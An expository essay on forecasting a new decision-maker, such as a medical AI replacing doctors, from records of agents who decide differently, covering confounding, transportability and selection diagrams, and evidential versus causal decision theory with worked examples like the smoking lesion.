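# Predicting a New Agent from the Behaviour of Agents That Decide Differently

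## The prediction problem and the ideas it needs

Predicting a new agent from the behaviour of agents that decide differently is a problem in statistics, economics and decision theory. A forecaster fits a model to the choices of some agents, then uses it to predict an agent that chooses in another way. Economists face this problem when a policy change gives people new reasons for their choices, and AI developers face it when they judge a new system by records of people or earlier systems. Such forecasts often succeed, but they can fail when a pattern in the data came from how the earlier agents made decisions, because the new agent may not reproduce that pattern.

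Suppose a hospital has ten years of records, each listing what a doctor observed about a patient, which treatment the doctor chose and whether the patient recovered. The hospital now installs an AI system that chooses treatments itself. The system estimates the effect of each treatment from clinical trials and picks the one with the best expected result, rather than copying the doctors. Arrangements close to this already exist. The law firm Holland & Knight's alert *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three pilots that Utah announced in October 2026. In one, an app made by Nolla Health scores the severity of acne from photographs of the face and selects a prescription.

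The doctors in this example are the source agents, whose observed behaviour supplies the data. The AI system is the target agent, whose behaviour or results the hospital wants to predict. A behavioural model is a fitted description that predicts actions, or outcomes given actions, from observed circumstances. Transporting a relation means learning it from source agents and using it to make predictions about the target agent.

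### Three questions about one set of records

The hospital's managers might use the records to answer three questions about the AI system. The behaviour question is what the system will do, such as whether it will give a strong antibiotic to a feverish patient of seventy. The effect question is what will follow if it gives the antibiotic. The evidence question is how ill the patient is likely to be, given that the system chose the antibiotic. A nurse who sees a doctor order intensive care learns something about how ill the patient is before any treatment begins, and may expect to learn as much from the same order when a machine gives it.

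It is easy to answer one of these questions with a number that belongs to another, as a well-known case in medicine shows. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. A rule-learning program found that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death than other patients. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that these patients died less often than average. A system that used the finding to send asthmatics home would have deprived them of the care that lowered their risk.

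The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance), compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the researchers didn't use them in the clinic, because nobody could see what other similar patterns the networks contained. When Caruana and colleagues later analysed a dataset of 14,199 of these patients with a newer kind of model, they found the asthma pattern again.

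More data would not have helped. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) points out that when a model predicts outcomes from patients' characteristics, its forecasts rest on the assumption that treatment decisions continue as before. If those decisions change and the model is still accurate, that doesn't prove it was a good guide to them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) imagines a medical centre that has given palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and now wants to treat fewer of them. It reserves the therapy for those whom a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so these patients no longer receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation,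 so the patients who would have benefited die sooner, and the model separates short from long survivors even better than before.

### Decision rules and decision procedures

An agent's decision rule, or policy, gives the probability of each action for whatever the agent observes. The usual notation is π(d | c), the probability of action d in observed circumstances c. A doctor who gives an antibiotic to nine in ten severely ill patients has π(antibiotic | severe) = 0.9. The agent's decision procedure is how it arrives at that rule, such as by maximising expected utility, imitating others or following a habit.

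Records contain samples of an agent's rule, only for circumstances that came up, and do not contain its procedure. Suppose one doctor gives a drug because her colleagues do, and another because he has read the trials. As long as her colleagues follow the trial results, the two doctors leave identical records. Then a new trial finds that the drug harms patients with kidney disease. The doctor who reads trials stops giving it to those patients, while the other continues until her colleagues stop.

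Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, construct an exact case. A medical AI system chooses between two treatments, d = 0 and d = 1, so as to make a good outcome as likely as possible. The outcome also depends on blood pressure, Z, and on which of five equally common types the patient belongs to, which no observer can see. Bellot and colleagues write down two internal models of the world that the system might be using. Both models imply exactly the same frequencies of blood pressure and outcome under each treatment, so no record of ordinary patients can tell them apart, and both favour d = 1. Now the system meets patients who also take a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at Z = 1. Working through the equations gives these chances of a good outcome:

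| Internal model | Treatment | Ordinary patients | Patients on the second drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | d = 0 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| A | d = 1 | 3/5 | 4/5 |
| B | d = 0 | 2/5 | 4/5 |
| B | d = 1 | 3/5 | 2/5 |

The system keeps choosing d = 1 with model A but switches to d = 0 with model B. The choices differ only because the models disagree about the three types of patient who never have Z = 1 unless a drug causes it. Nobody had observed these patients with Z = 1, so the models could differ freely about them and still fit every record.

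Tests of agreement have the same limit. According to Holland & Knight, before Utah relaxes physicians' oversight of the acne app, its prescriptions must match the reviewing physicians' determinations at least 95% of the time, and it must not miss any case that needs a physician immediately. This is a sensible check, but it compares the app's rule with the physicians' rule only on the patients who came. It gives much less assurance about a patient unlike any of them, because the app's answer for that patient depends on its procedure.

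### Causal graphs, confounders and interventions

To keep the effect question and the evidence question apart one needs a little notation. The conditional probability P(y | d) is the probability of y among the cases where d holds. Suppose that half of the hospital's patients with some infection are severely ill, and that doctors give a drug to 90% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones. Severe patients recover 50% of the time with the drug and 30% without it; mild patients recover 90% of the time with it and 80% without. The drug helps both groups. Yet nine in ten of the treated patients are severe, so that

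P(recovery | drug) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54,

while the same sum for untreated patients gives 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.75. In the raw records, the drug goes with worse results.

A causal graph shows where such a reversal comes from. Its nodes are variables, and an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effect. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' graph for early lung cancer, an arrow runs from treatment (surgery or radiotherapy) to survival. Arrows also run from the patient's age to survival and to treatment, because older patients are less likely to get surgery. Age is therefore a confounder, a common cause of an action and an outcome, as severity is in the hospital example. A confounder makes the action and the outcome correlate even if neither affects the other. A genetic variant in the lung cancer graph affects survival but did not influence the doctors' decisions, so it is not a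 confounder.

One variable screens off a second from a third when, once the first is known, the second gives no further information about the third. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, gives the example of cigarette lighters. Carrying a lighter is associated with a higher risk of stroke because smokers carry lighters. Smoking screens off the lighter from the stroke, so the association disappears among smokers alone or non-smokers alone. In a graph, knowing the value of a common cause blocks the path that runs through it, while knowing the value of a common effect opens the path between its causes. For example, an infection and an allergy that can each cause a rash may be unrelated in the population at large, but a patient with a rash and no allergy probably has the infection.

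An intervention, written do(d), sets an action to d from outside, so that its usual causes no longer influence it. Assigning the drug by the toss of a coin is an example. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give the operation a precise form. They write each variable in the graph as a function of its direct causes and of background factors outside the model. To intervene on treatment they delete the function that normally determines it, put a constant in its place and leave every other function as it was. P(y | do(d)) is the probability of y in the altered model, and it is also what a randomised experiment measures. For the hospital, where the drug now goes to severe and mild patients alike,

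P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70,

and without the drug the figure is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55. The drug now comes out ahead, as it should.

The calculation works only if severity is the only confounder and is recorded. Real doctors also react to things they never write down. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI for treating sepsis, gives clinicians' overall impression of a patient as one example, and describes the assumption that no confounder is missing from the data as rarely true.

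### Expected utility and two ways to compute it

Some target agents choose by weighing outcomes, and their choice can depend on whether they use P(y | d) or P(y | do(d)). An act's expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If she studies, she has a 90% chance of passing, with utility 1 for passing without any fun and −8 for failing despite the work, so her expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1. If she does not study, she has a 20% chance of passing, with utility 5 for passing and −2 for failing, so her expected utility is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. She should study because that has the higher expected utility.

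The formula leaves open which probability belongs in it. Evidential decision theory weighs each outcome by its probability given the act:

EU(d) = Σ P(y | d) · U(d, y), summed over the outcomes y.

Causal decision theory weighs each outcome by the probability that the act would bring it about, which in the notation of interventions is

EU(d) = Σ P(y | do(d)) · U(d, y).

Some other formulations of causal decision theory use what would happen if the agent were to act, and others use hypotheses about what depends causally on the act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, these formulations make equivalent recommendations when their background assumptions hold. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who set out the distinction between evidential and causal decision theory in 1978, held that the evidential sum measures how welcome the news of an act would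 be, while the causal sum measures how well the act serves the agent's goals.

The two sums are equal for the student because the only reason studying is evidence of passing is that it helps her pass. They differ when there is a confounder. Tobacco companies once suggested that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Suppose an agent believes this, and puts the probability of cancer at 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she does not. Smoking is worth 1 to her and cancer −10. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* calculates that smoking scores −7 and abstaining −2 on the evidential sum, so she should abstain. On the causal sum, her risk of cancer is the same whether or not she smokes, so smoking scores exactly 1 more than abstaining.

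Defenders of evidential decision theory reply by appealing to screening off. If the gene works by producing a desire to smoke, an agent who notices how strongly she wants a cigarette already has the evidence, and she learns nothing more about her genes by lighting one. The probability of cancer is then the same whether or not she smokes, so evidential decision theory also permits her to smoke. It is harder to settle whether a reply like this is always available. The best-known test is Newcomb's problem, where the confounder is the agent's own earlier brain state. That state leads to her choice, and a reliable predictor has already scanned it to decide how much money to put in a box.

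Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, considers the matter settled. He argues that an agent who put P(y | d) into the formula would avoid the doctor to lower its chance of being seriously ill, and would tamper with barometers to prevent storms. An agent that cared only about recovery would make a similar mistake if it took its probabilities directly from the doctors' records. It would compare 0.54 with 0.75 and withhold a drug that helps everyone. But under the evidential theory, an agent should use its own probabilities, given all it knows, and an AI system that knows it is not one of the doctors may have no reason to adopt their frequencies as its own probabilities.

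Of the three questions about that system, the behaviour question is simply what its decision rule is. The evidence question also depends on the rule, because what an order for the drug indicates about a patient depends on which patients the system would give it to. The effect question does not depend on the rule, provided the drug works the same way on the same patients whoever prescribes it. Pearl and Bareinboim express such conditions in selection diagrams, causal graphs with extra nodes for the mechanisms that differ between two populations.

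## When the link between an act and an outcome carries over

Pearl and Bareinboim introduce their theory with a randomised trial in Los Angeles. The trial measures the effect of a treatment X on an outcome Y separately for each age group Z. They ask what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average and nobody has run a trial. Researchers have only observational data from New York, including people's ages.

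A natural answer keeps the age-specific effects from Los Angeles and weights them by the ages of New Yorkers. If P stands for probabilities in Los Angeles and P* for those in New York, the formula is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z), summed over the age groups z.

Suppose the treatment cures 80% of people under fifty and 50% of everyone else, and that people under fifty make up 70% of Los Angeles but only 40% of New York. The cure rate is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71 in Los Angeles, and it should be 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62 in New York. Demographers have made this kind of correction, called standardisation, for about a century. Pearl and Bareinboim asked what must be true of the two cities for the correction to be right.

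Suppose the studies in the example had recorded language proficiency instead of age. Proficiency affects neither the treatment nor the outcome, but it is correlated with age and differs between the two cities. If New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos but learn the language earlier, the Los Angeles result holds in New York unchanged, and reweighting it by proficiency would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the result may need that correction. Because the studies didn't record age, their data can be identical in both cases. Choosing the right formula therefore requires knowing why proficiency differs between the cities, which further analysis of the recorded variables can't reveal.

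### Selection diagrams and the test for transport

A selection diagram records such knowledge. It starts from a causal graph that the two populations share. Wherever the mechanism behind a variable might differ between them, the analyst adds a node S with an arrow into that variable. The mechanism is the function that produces the variable from its causes, together with the distribution of the background factors that enter the function. S points to age in the example with ages and to proficiency in the example with languages. Leaving out an S node assumes that the mechanism is the same in both populations, so conclusions drawn from the diagram depend mainly on the missing arrows. Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, draws outside interventions in the same way, as an extra cause of the variable whose mechanism they alter.

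Moving from one population to the other then means changing the value of S. The effect in New York, P*(y | do(x)), becomes P(y | do(x), s*), where s* is the value of S for New York.

The definition of transportability assumes that the analyst has observational and experimental data from the source population and observational data from the target. A causal relation is transportable if these data determine a single value for it in the target, regardless of the functions and probabilities underlying the diagram.

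To find out whether they do, one rewrites P(y | do(x), s*) with the do-calculus, a set of three rules. Each rule permits one kind of step when the graph blocks certain paths: dropping an observation, exchanging an intervention for an observation, or dropping an intervention. The aim is an expression in which S and the do-operator never occur in the same term. Experiments in the source population can supply any term without S, and passive observation of the target can supply any term without a do-operator. For the two cities this takes two lines:

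P(y | do(x), s*) = Σ P(y | do(x), z, s*) · P(z | do(x), s*)

= Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P(z | s*).

S drops out of the first factor because it can reach the outcome only through age, which that factor already holds fixed. The intervention drops out of the second factor because treating people doesn't change their age. This leaves the standardisation formula.

The same reasoning gives a visual test, which is to delete every arrow into X, hold X and Z fixed, and look for an open path from S to Y. If there is none, Pearl and Bareinboim call Z S-admissible, and the effect of X on Y within each level of Z is the same in both populations. If X also does not affect any variable in Z, averaging these effects over the target population's distribution of Z gives the overall effect there.

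Weighting by P*(z) would be wrong if the treatment changed Z. Suppose a trial finds that cholesterol is a good stand-in for heart disease, but people's cholesterol later starts responding differently to the drug. If nothing confounds the drug with cholesterol, the right weights are P*(z | x), the distribution of cholesterol levels among people in the new population who take the drug. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) compares the formulas for age, language and a marker such as cholesterol. Which formula applies depends on the graph of the three variables and the position of S in it.

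Some effects do not carry over at all. In the smallest example, a hidden factor U influences both X and Y, and S points to Y. Let U be the result of a fair coin toss, and suppose that people left to themselves always choose X = U. In the source population, Y = 1 exactly when X differs from U, so Y is always 0 when people choose freely and 1 half the time when an experimenter assigns X. In the target, suppose either that Y = 1 exactly when X equals U, or that Y is always 1. People in the target who choose freely have X = U, so an observer would see Y = 1 every time in both cases. But if someone assigned X = 1 to everybody there, Y would be 1 for half of them in the first case and for all of them in the second. Even perfect observations of both populations, combined with every possible experiment in the source, cannot distinguish the two cases.

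Failing to find a derivation does not show that none exists, and Pearl and Bareinboim admit that their simpler recursive procedure misses some transportable effects. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives an algorithm that misses none. It splits the graph into clusters of variables connected by hidden common causes. For each piece of the problem, it checks whether source experiments supply the answer unchanged or whether observations of the target determine it. It returns either a correct transport formula or a structure called an s-hedge, which shows that the effect is not transportable.

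An s-hedge consists of two nested clusters of variables, each connected by hidden common causes and each with an S node pointing into it. Only the larger cluster contains the action, and both lead to the outcome. Bareinboim and Pearl prove that an effect is transportable if and only if the diagram contains no s-hedge for it or for a part of it. They also prove that the three rules of the do-calculus are enough to derive a transport formula whenever one exists.

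These proofs cover the worst case, in which any variable may change the effect of any other. An analyst who assumes more, for instance that the influences add up, can sometimes transport an effect that the algorithm rejects. A combination of studies may also determine an effect that no single study does. Pearl criticizes the usual practice of taking a weighted average of all the studies as "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas".

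### Drawing a new decision rule into the diagram

Most uses of the theory keep the decision-maker and change its surroundings. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025), for example, uses S nodes to mark how a new environment differs from earlier ones, for an agent that must learn which actions work best there. When an AI system takes over from doctors, the decision-maker changes and the surroundings stay the same. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, treat any environment as a collection of autonomous mechanisms. On that view, a decision rule is one more mechanism that someone can replace without changing the others.

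So let D be the decision, C the circumstances that the agent observes, Y the outcome and U a common cause of D and Y, such as how ill the patient is. The decision may affect the outcome too. The only S node points into D:

S → D ← U → Y, with further arrows C → D and D → Y.

*Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) uses Correa and Bareinboim's definition of a soft intervention, which is the replacement of one mechanism with another. The new mechanism may depend on other variables and on chance. The intervention do(d), which sets D to a constant, is the special case in which the new mechanism depends on neither. Unlike in the example of the two cities, the forecaster has only source data, because there are no observations of a system that has not yet been deployed.

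Predicting the system's behaviour means finding P*(d | c), the probability that it chooses d in circumstances c. S points directly into D, so holding the circumstances fixed does not block its effect, and an S node does not limit how much the system's way of deciding can differ from the doctors'. For any set of doctors' records and any prescribing rule, some model that fits the diagram has the doctors producing those records and the system following that rule. Source data alone therefore leave P*(d | c) anywhere between 0 and 1. A forecaster who expects the system to prescribe as the doctors did is in effect removing the S node, and needs a reason to do so.

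The effect question has a much better answer. An intervention on D removes every arrow into D, including the one from S. After that S is connected to nothing, and

P*(y | do(d)) = P(y | do(d)).

Pearl and Bareinboim state this as a corollary for any S node that points directly into the treatment. They explain that populations may differ in who tends to get treated, but randomisation in the source experiment removes these differences. The equation does not provide a way to obtain its right-hand side. A hospital with no trial has to compute it from records, and can do so only if the records contain the confounders.

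The correlation P(y | d), which answers the evidence question, generally does not carry over. D is a common effect of S and U, so conditioning on D opens the path S → D ← U → Y. In the hospital, who makes the decisions may be unrelated to how ill a patient is, but the two become related once we know what was ordered. An order for intensive care is strong evidence of grave illness if it comes from a doctor who reserves it for the gravest cases, but no evidence if it comes from a system that sends everybody there.

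The new correlation can still be computed if the records include U and the forecaster knows the new rule π*(d | u). Splitting the cases by U gives

P*(y | d) = Σ P(y | d, u) · P*(u | d), summed over the values u.

The first factor comes from the source data unchanged, because D and U together screen off S from Y. Pearl makes the general point that once an action and all its direct causes are known, it is superfluous to ask whether an outside intervention produced the action. The second factor follows from Bayes' rule:

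P*(u | d) = P(u) · π*(d | u) / Σ P(u′) · π*(d | u′), with the sum over all values u′.

Two conditions are easy to overlook. First, P(u) must be the same for the new agent, so the system must handle the same mix of patients as the doctors did. Second, the source agents must sometimes have taken action d at every u where the new agent takes it. Otherwise there are no cases from which to estimate P(y | d, u). Methods that reweight recorded choices to evaluate a new rule require the same overlap.

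Doctors react to things they never write in the patient's chart, so their orders carry information about severity even among patients with identical charts. If a system reads only the chart, its orders carry no such extra information. Among patients with the same chart c, its correlations therefore equal the causal effects: P*(y | d, c) = P(y | do(d), c). The doctors' figure for those patients, P(y | d, c), may be quite different, so the hospital would need a trial, or a record of what the doctors saw, to predict the system's results from theirs.

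### The smoking lesion in numbers

The smoking example fits the same diagram, with the imagined gene as the common cause U. Many versions use a lesion instead of a gene.

Suppose 20% of people have the lesion. Of those, 80% smoke, compared with 20% of everyone else. The risk of cancer is 50% with the lesion and 5% without it, and smoking is harmless. Smokers with the lesion then make up 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of the population, and smokers without it make up 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% as well. Half of all smokers have the lesion, so their cancer rate is

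0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 27.5%.

Non-smokers with the lesion make up 4% of the population, and non-smokers without it make up 64%. About 5.9% of non-smokers (4/68) have the lesion, and about 7.6% get cancer.

A target agent drawn from the same population also has a 20% chance of having the lesion. If its rule for deciding whether to smoke ignores the lesion, for example by tossing a coin or smoking whenever cigarettes are cheap, its smoking is no evidence about the lesion. Its risk is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 14% whether it smokes or not. Suppose the rule depends slightly on the lesion, so that the agent smokes with probability 55% when it has the lesion and 45% when it does not. Among such agents, 0.11/0.47, or 23.4%, of those who smoke have the lesion, and the formula gives a risk of about 15.5% for smokers and 12.6% for non-smokers.

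| Decision rule | Smokes with lesion | Smokes without lesion | Cancer if smoking | Cancer if not smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source agents | 80% | 20% | 27.5% | 7.6% |
| Ignores the lesion | 50% | 50% | 14% | 14% |
| Leans slightly on it | 55% | 45% | 15.5% | 12.6% |
| Reversed | 20% | 80% | 7.6% | 27.5% |

The last row shows that a new rule can even reverse the correlation. A forecaster who doesn't know the rule can say only that the cancer rate among agents who smoke is between 5%, the rate for people without the lesion, and 50%, the rate for people with it. Smoking has no effect on cancer in any row, and 14% of agents get cancer whichever of the four rules they follow.

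An agent that took the source figures as its own would think that abstaining cuts its risk by about twenty percentage points. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, calls evidential decision theory naive when it uses such probabilities uncritically. The tickle defence, which appeals to the agent's own urge to smoke, is one way to avoid them. The size of the mistake also depends on the agent's own decision rule. If the agent's choice depends slightly on the lesion, smoking is evidence of a higher risk, but the difference is only about three percentage points.

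### Knowing where the agents differ

Everything so far depends on the assumption that S points only into D, which can't be derived from the diagram. Pearl and Bareinboim say that their method relies on an analyst who knows, at least qualitatively, where two populations may differ, and that this takes more knowledge than drawing a causal graph for one population. A cautious analyst could add an S node to every variable, but then the source data would be useless.

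Changing the agent can easily change more than the decision. Bareinboim and Pearl mention treatments that come in several versions, such as "exercise at least 15 minutes a day". If doctors explain a prescription but the system just issues it, patients may take the drug less reliably, so the same prescription has a different effect. S then points to Y as well. If severely ill patients avoid a hospital run by software, S points to U.

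Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, shows how a correction like the one for New York fails in such cases. Suppose the effect of schooling on test results is b + g·W, where W is the amount of extra tutoring and g is how much each unit of tutoring changes that effect. Reweighting adjusts for a different amount of tutoring, but it takes g from the source population. Extra tutoring may help pupils in one place, where it lets them review what they heard in class, and harm them in another, where classmates look down on those who need it. The sign of g then differs between the two places, and better data on W will not correct the prediction.

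Sometimes the new way of acting itself changes the other mechanisms. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* retells a case that the philosopher Daniel Steel took from the anthropologist James Scott. An irrigation project in a Malaysian village made it possible to grow two rice crops a year, and at first rich and poor both gained. But the first crop now had to be harvested quickly, and landowners found it better to rent combine harvesters than to hire labourers. Wages fell, and landowners cut back on the feasts and harvest bonuses they had used to secure labour. Even a forecaster who knew everything about the village before the project would have had no record of how it worked after these changes.

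In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), Steel calls the underlying difficulty the extrapolator's circle. People extrapolate because they cannot study the target directly. To justify the extrapolation, they must show that the target resembles the source in the ways that matter causally. But if they knew enough about the target to show that, they could apparently work out the answer without the source. Critics of animal experiments use this argument against drawing conclusions about people from rats.

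Transportability theory answers part of the critics' complaint. The only New York data the formula needs are residents' ages, which could not reveal the effect by themselves when hidden factors confound treatment and outcome. Bareinboim and Pearl call an effect "trivially transportable" when one can compute it from the target population's data alone, and in those cases the critics are right. The same circularity still arises for the theory's assumptions, because somebody has to justify leaving out the other S nodes.

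Steel replies that partial knowledge can justify this, through a method he calls comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the chain of steps from cause to effect in the source. They then compare source and target only at the steps where a difference is likely and would matter, preferably at a late step through which the whole influence must pass. His main example is aflatoxin, a mould toxin that causes liver cancer in rats but was not found to do so in mice. Researchers could not run a trial on humans, and although people exposed to aflatoxin had more liver cancer, many of them also had hepatitis B, a major cause of the disease.

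Researchers compared how mice, rats and humans process the toxin. The first phase of metabolism is similar in all three, but in the second phase mice detoxify the substance very effectively, while rats and humans do not. The toxin also caused the same kind of mutation in rats as in human cells in the laboratory. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better guide to humans without tracing the entire process in a human body. Khosrowi notes that the philosopher Julian Reiss doubts whether even this case avoided the circle.

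Khosrowi's own objection is more damaging for forecasts about new agents. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed and fallen ill, and the task was to find the cause. Predicting what a new intervention will do is harder, because it has left no traces in the target population. He gives the example of free bed nets against malaria. They work in one region if people hang them up properly, but elsewhere people might use them for fishing. Where nobody has handed out nets, everyone has zero nets, so statistics on that population cannot show what people would do with them. Khosrowi suggests other kinds of evidence, such as testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes or asking residents how they would use a net, although people can misjudge or misreport what they would do.

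The hospital is better placed than this in one respect, because it can run the system on old charts before any patient depends on it. This shows what the system orders for those charts, but not how patients would fare. A trial on the doctors' patients shows the effects of the treatments. Predicting the system's results requires both kinds of information, so the older data are still needed. The chart is also the kind of late step that Steel recommends checking, since severity can affect the system's orders only through what the chart contains.

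That check depends on how well the hospital understands the chart. Doctors order more tests when they are worried about a patient, so a list of tests can convey their unwritten impression to a system that never sees the patient. The system may then behave like the agent whose choice depends slightly on the lesion, even though no entry in the chart is labelled "severity". If doctors change how they order tests after the system takes over, the old charts no longer show what it will do with the new ones.

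## Whether an agent should count itself among those it has observed

An agent that uses records of other agents to decide what to do has to judge whether those agents were enough like it. In the smoking lesion example above, 27.5% of smokers get cancer but only 7.6% of non-smokers, although smoking is harmless. Suppose an agent in this population rates the pleasure of smoking at 5 and cancer at −100. If it takes those percentages as its own risks, the expected utility under evidential decision theory is 5 − 27.5 = −22.5 for smoking and −7.6 for abstaining. The agent therefore abstains, giving up the pleasure without making cancer any less likely.

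David Lewis, who helped to develop causal decision theory, called this "the ostrich's useless policy of managing the news". *Egan and Agents*, which defends a modified evidential theory, quotes him and works through a variant by the philosopher Huw Price, in which Coco loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. Chocolate doesn't cause migraines, but the bodily state that leads to them also makes people eat chocolate. Coco puts the chance that he is in that state at 90% if he eats chocolate and 20% if he doesn't. If a migraine is worth −100 and chocolate is worth 1, eating has an expected value of −89 and abstaining has one of −20. But what Coco eats doesn't affect whether he is already in that state.

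Defenders of evidential decision theory answer that these agents have left out things they know about themselves that no survey of smokers recorded. The defenders disagree about which of these things matters.

### What the agent knows about its own mind

The tickle defence relies on the agent noticing an urge to smoke, which not every agent will feel. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) explains that Ellery Eells relied instead on a metatickle, a proposition about what the agent believes and wants. Eells assumed that a common cause can make a rational agent smoke only by giving it beliefs and desires that make smoking the best option, and that the agent knows this.

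Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. If the lesion affects smoking only through T, then T screens off the lesion from the act:

P(lesion | smoke, T) = P(lesion | abstain, T).

For an agent that knows T, smoking therefore scores exactly 5 more than abstaining, just as in causal decision theory.

Richard Jeffrey, who set out evidential decision theory in *The Logic of Decision*, had the agent take its own decision into account. Deciding and acting are separate events, because something can go wrong in between. An option A is ratifiable if an agent that had decided on A would not do better by performing some other option B:

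V(A | decided on A) ≥ V(B | decided on A), for every option B,

where V is evidential expected utility. Suppose the lesion influences what agents decide but not whether they carry it out. Once an agent has decided to abstain, going through with it gives no further evidence about the lesion, and smoking would be worth 5 more. Abstaining is therefore not ratifiable, while smoking is.

Sometimes no option passes this test. In an example by Andy Egan, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like them gone, but would much rather live among them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press. If he decides to press, he will expect to die and prefer not to press, but if he decides not to, he will think he is probably not a psychopath and prefer to press. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) are sceptical of ratifiability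 requirements because such requirements can forbid every option.

Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, objects even when exactly one option is ratifiable. He discusses a problem in which an accurate predictor has forecast whether the agent will choose C, with these utilities:

| Option | Forecast: C | Forecast: not C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

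Only B is ratifiable. An agent that had settled on A would infer that the forecast was "not C" and prefer B, and one that had settled on C would prefer A. Causal decision theory recommends B only if the agent's initial probability that the forecast was C is below 1/3. It recommends C between 1/3 and 1/2, and A above 1/2. Eells and William Harper counted this against causal decision theory. Armendt replies that the correct choice is the one with the highest causal expected utility given the agent's present beliefs. It is pleasant if the agent would also stay happy with that choice, but he does not think rationality requires it.

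### Which agents are comparable

Huw Price's *Against causal decision theory* (1986) starts from the principle that a probability judgement should use all the relevant evidence. *Egan and Agents* reconstructs the argument as it applies to Coco. Some people abstain because they have no appetite for chocolate. Others want it but abstain to avoid learning that a migraine is coming. Coco's figure of 20% describes abstainers in general, but he would be abstaining for the second reason, and he has no figure for people who do that. His reasoning would fully explain his abstinence, so abstaining would not suggest that he was free of the pre-migraine state. Price concludes that Coco should ignore the correlation and eat the chocolate, since he knows he will enjoy it.

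Statisticians would call Coco's original mistake selection bias. He treated himself as a random draw from all abstainers, although he would have come to abstain by a different process from the others.

Price's last step is harder to defend. *Egan and Agents* points out that if a missing probability is a reason to ignore a correlation, Paul should ignore the link between pressing the button and being a psychopath. He would then press it, and probably die. Besides, Coco lacks only one of the two probabilities being compared. If he eats chocolate because he craves it, he is doing what people in the pre-migraine state typically do, so the 90% figure still applies to him.

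*Egan and Agents* proposes using one probability for both options whenever the agent knows that its act cannot affect the state. If Coco uses 55%, the average of his two figures, eating scores −54 and abstaining −55. This gives the right answer, but to apply the rule he must already know which states his act affects, and evidential decision theory was supposed to work without that knowledge.

Another argument concerns what would happen if everybody followed the advice to abstain. Suppose every agent in the lesion population uses evidential reasoning, values smoking at 5 and cancer at −100, and does not know whether it has the lesion. They all start with the old records, make the same calculation and abstain. Since none of them smoke, their behaviour provides no evidence of a link between smoking and the lesion.

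Suppose one agent in a hundred smokes by accident, whatever the state of its brain, so that the records include some smokers. As in the whole population, 20% of these accidental smokers have the lesion, and 14% get cancer. If the agents use only records of agents like themselves, smoking scores 5 − 14 = −9 and abstaining scores −14. They all start to smoke, and records of the few who abstain by accident would give them no reason to stop. The advice to abstain depended on a correlation that disappears once everyone follows the advice. The smokers in the old records must have decided in some other way, had different desires or known something about their lesions, so they were never a good guide for these agents.

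This argument assumes that the lesion does not change what agents want. Suppose instead that smoking is worth 60 to agents with the lesion and 5 to everyone else. In the old records, the extra cancer risk associated with smoking amounts to a loss of about 20, so agents with the lesion smoke and the rest abstain. Smoking is now perfectly correlated with the lesion, although every agent reasons in the same way. In the new records, the risk is 50% for smokers and 5% for abstainers, an apparent loss of 45. That is less than 60 and more than 5, so nobody changes their behaviour, and the agents without the lesion keep abstaining even though they would enjoy smoking and it would not harm them.

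Eells's defence solves this version. An agent that values smoking at only 5 can work out that it has no lesion. Its risk is then 5% whether or not it smokes, so it smokes. An agent should therefore compare itself with others that share its desires as well as its way of reasoning.

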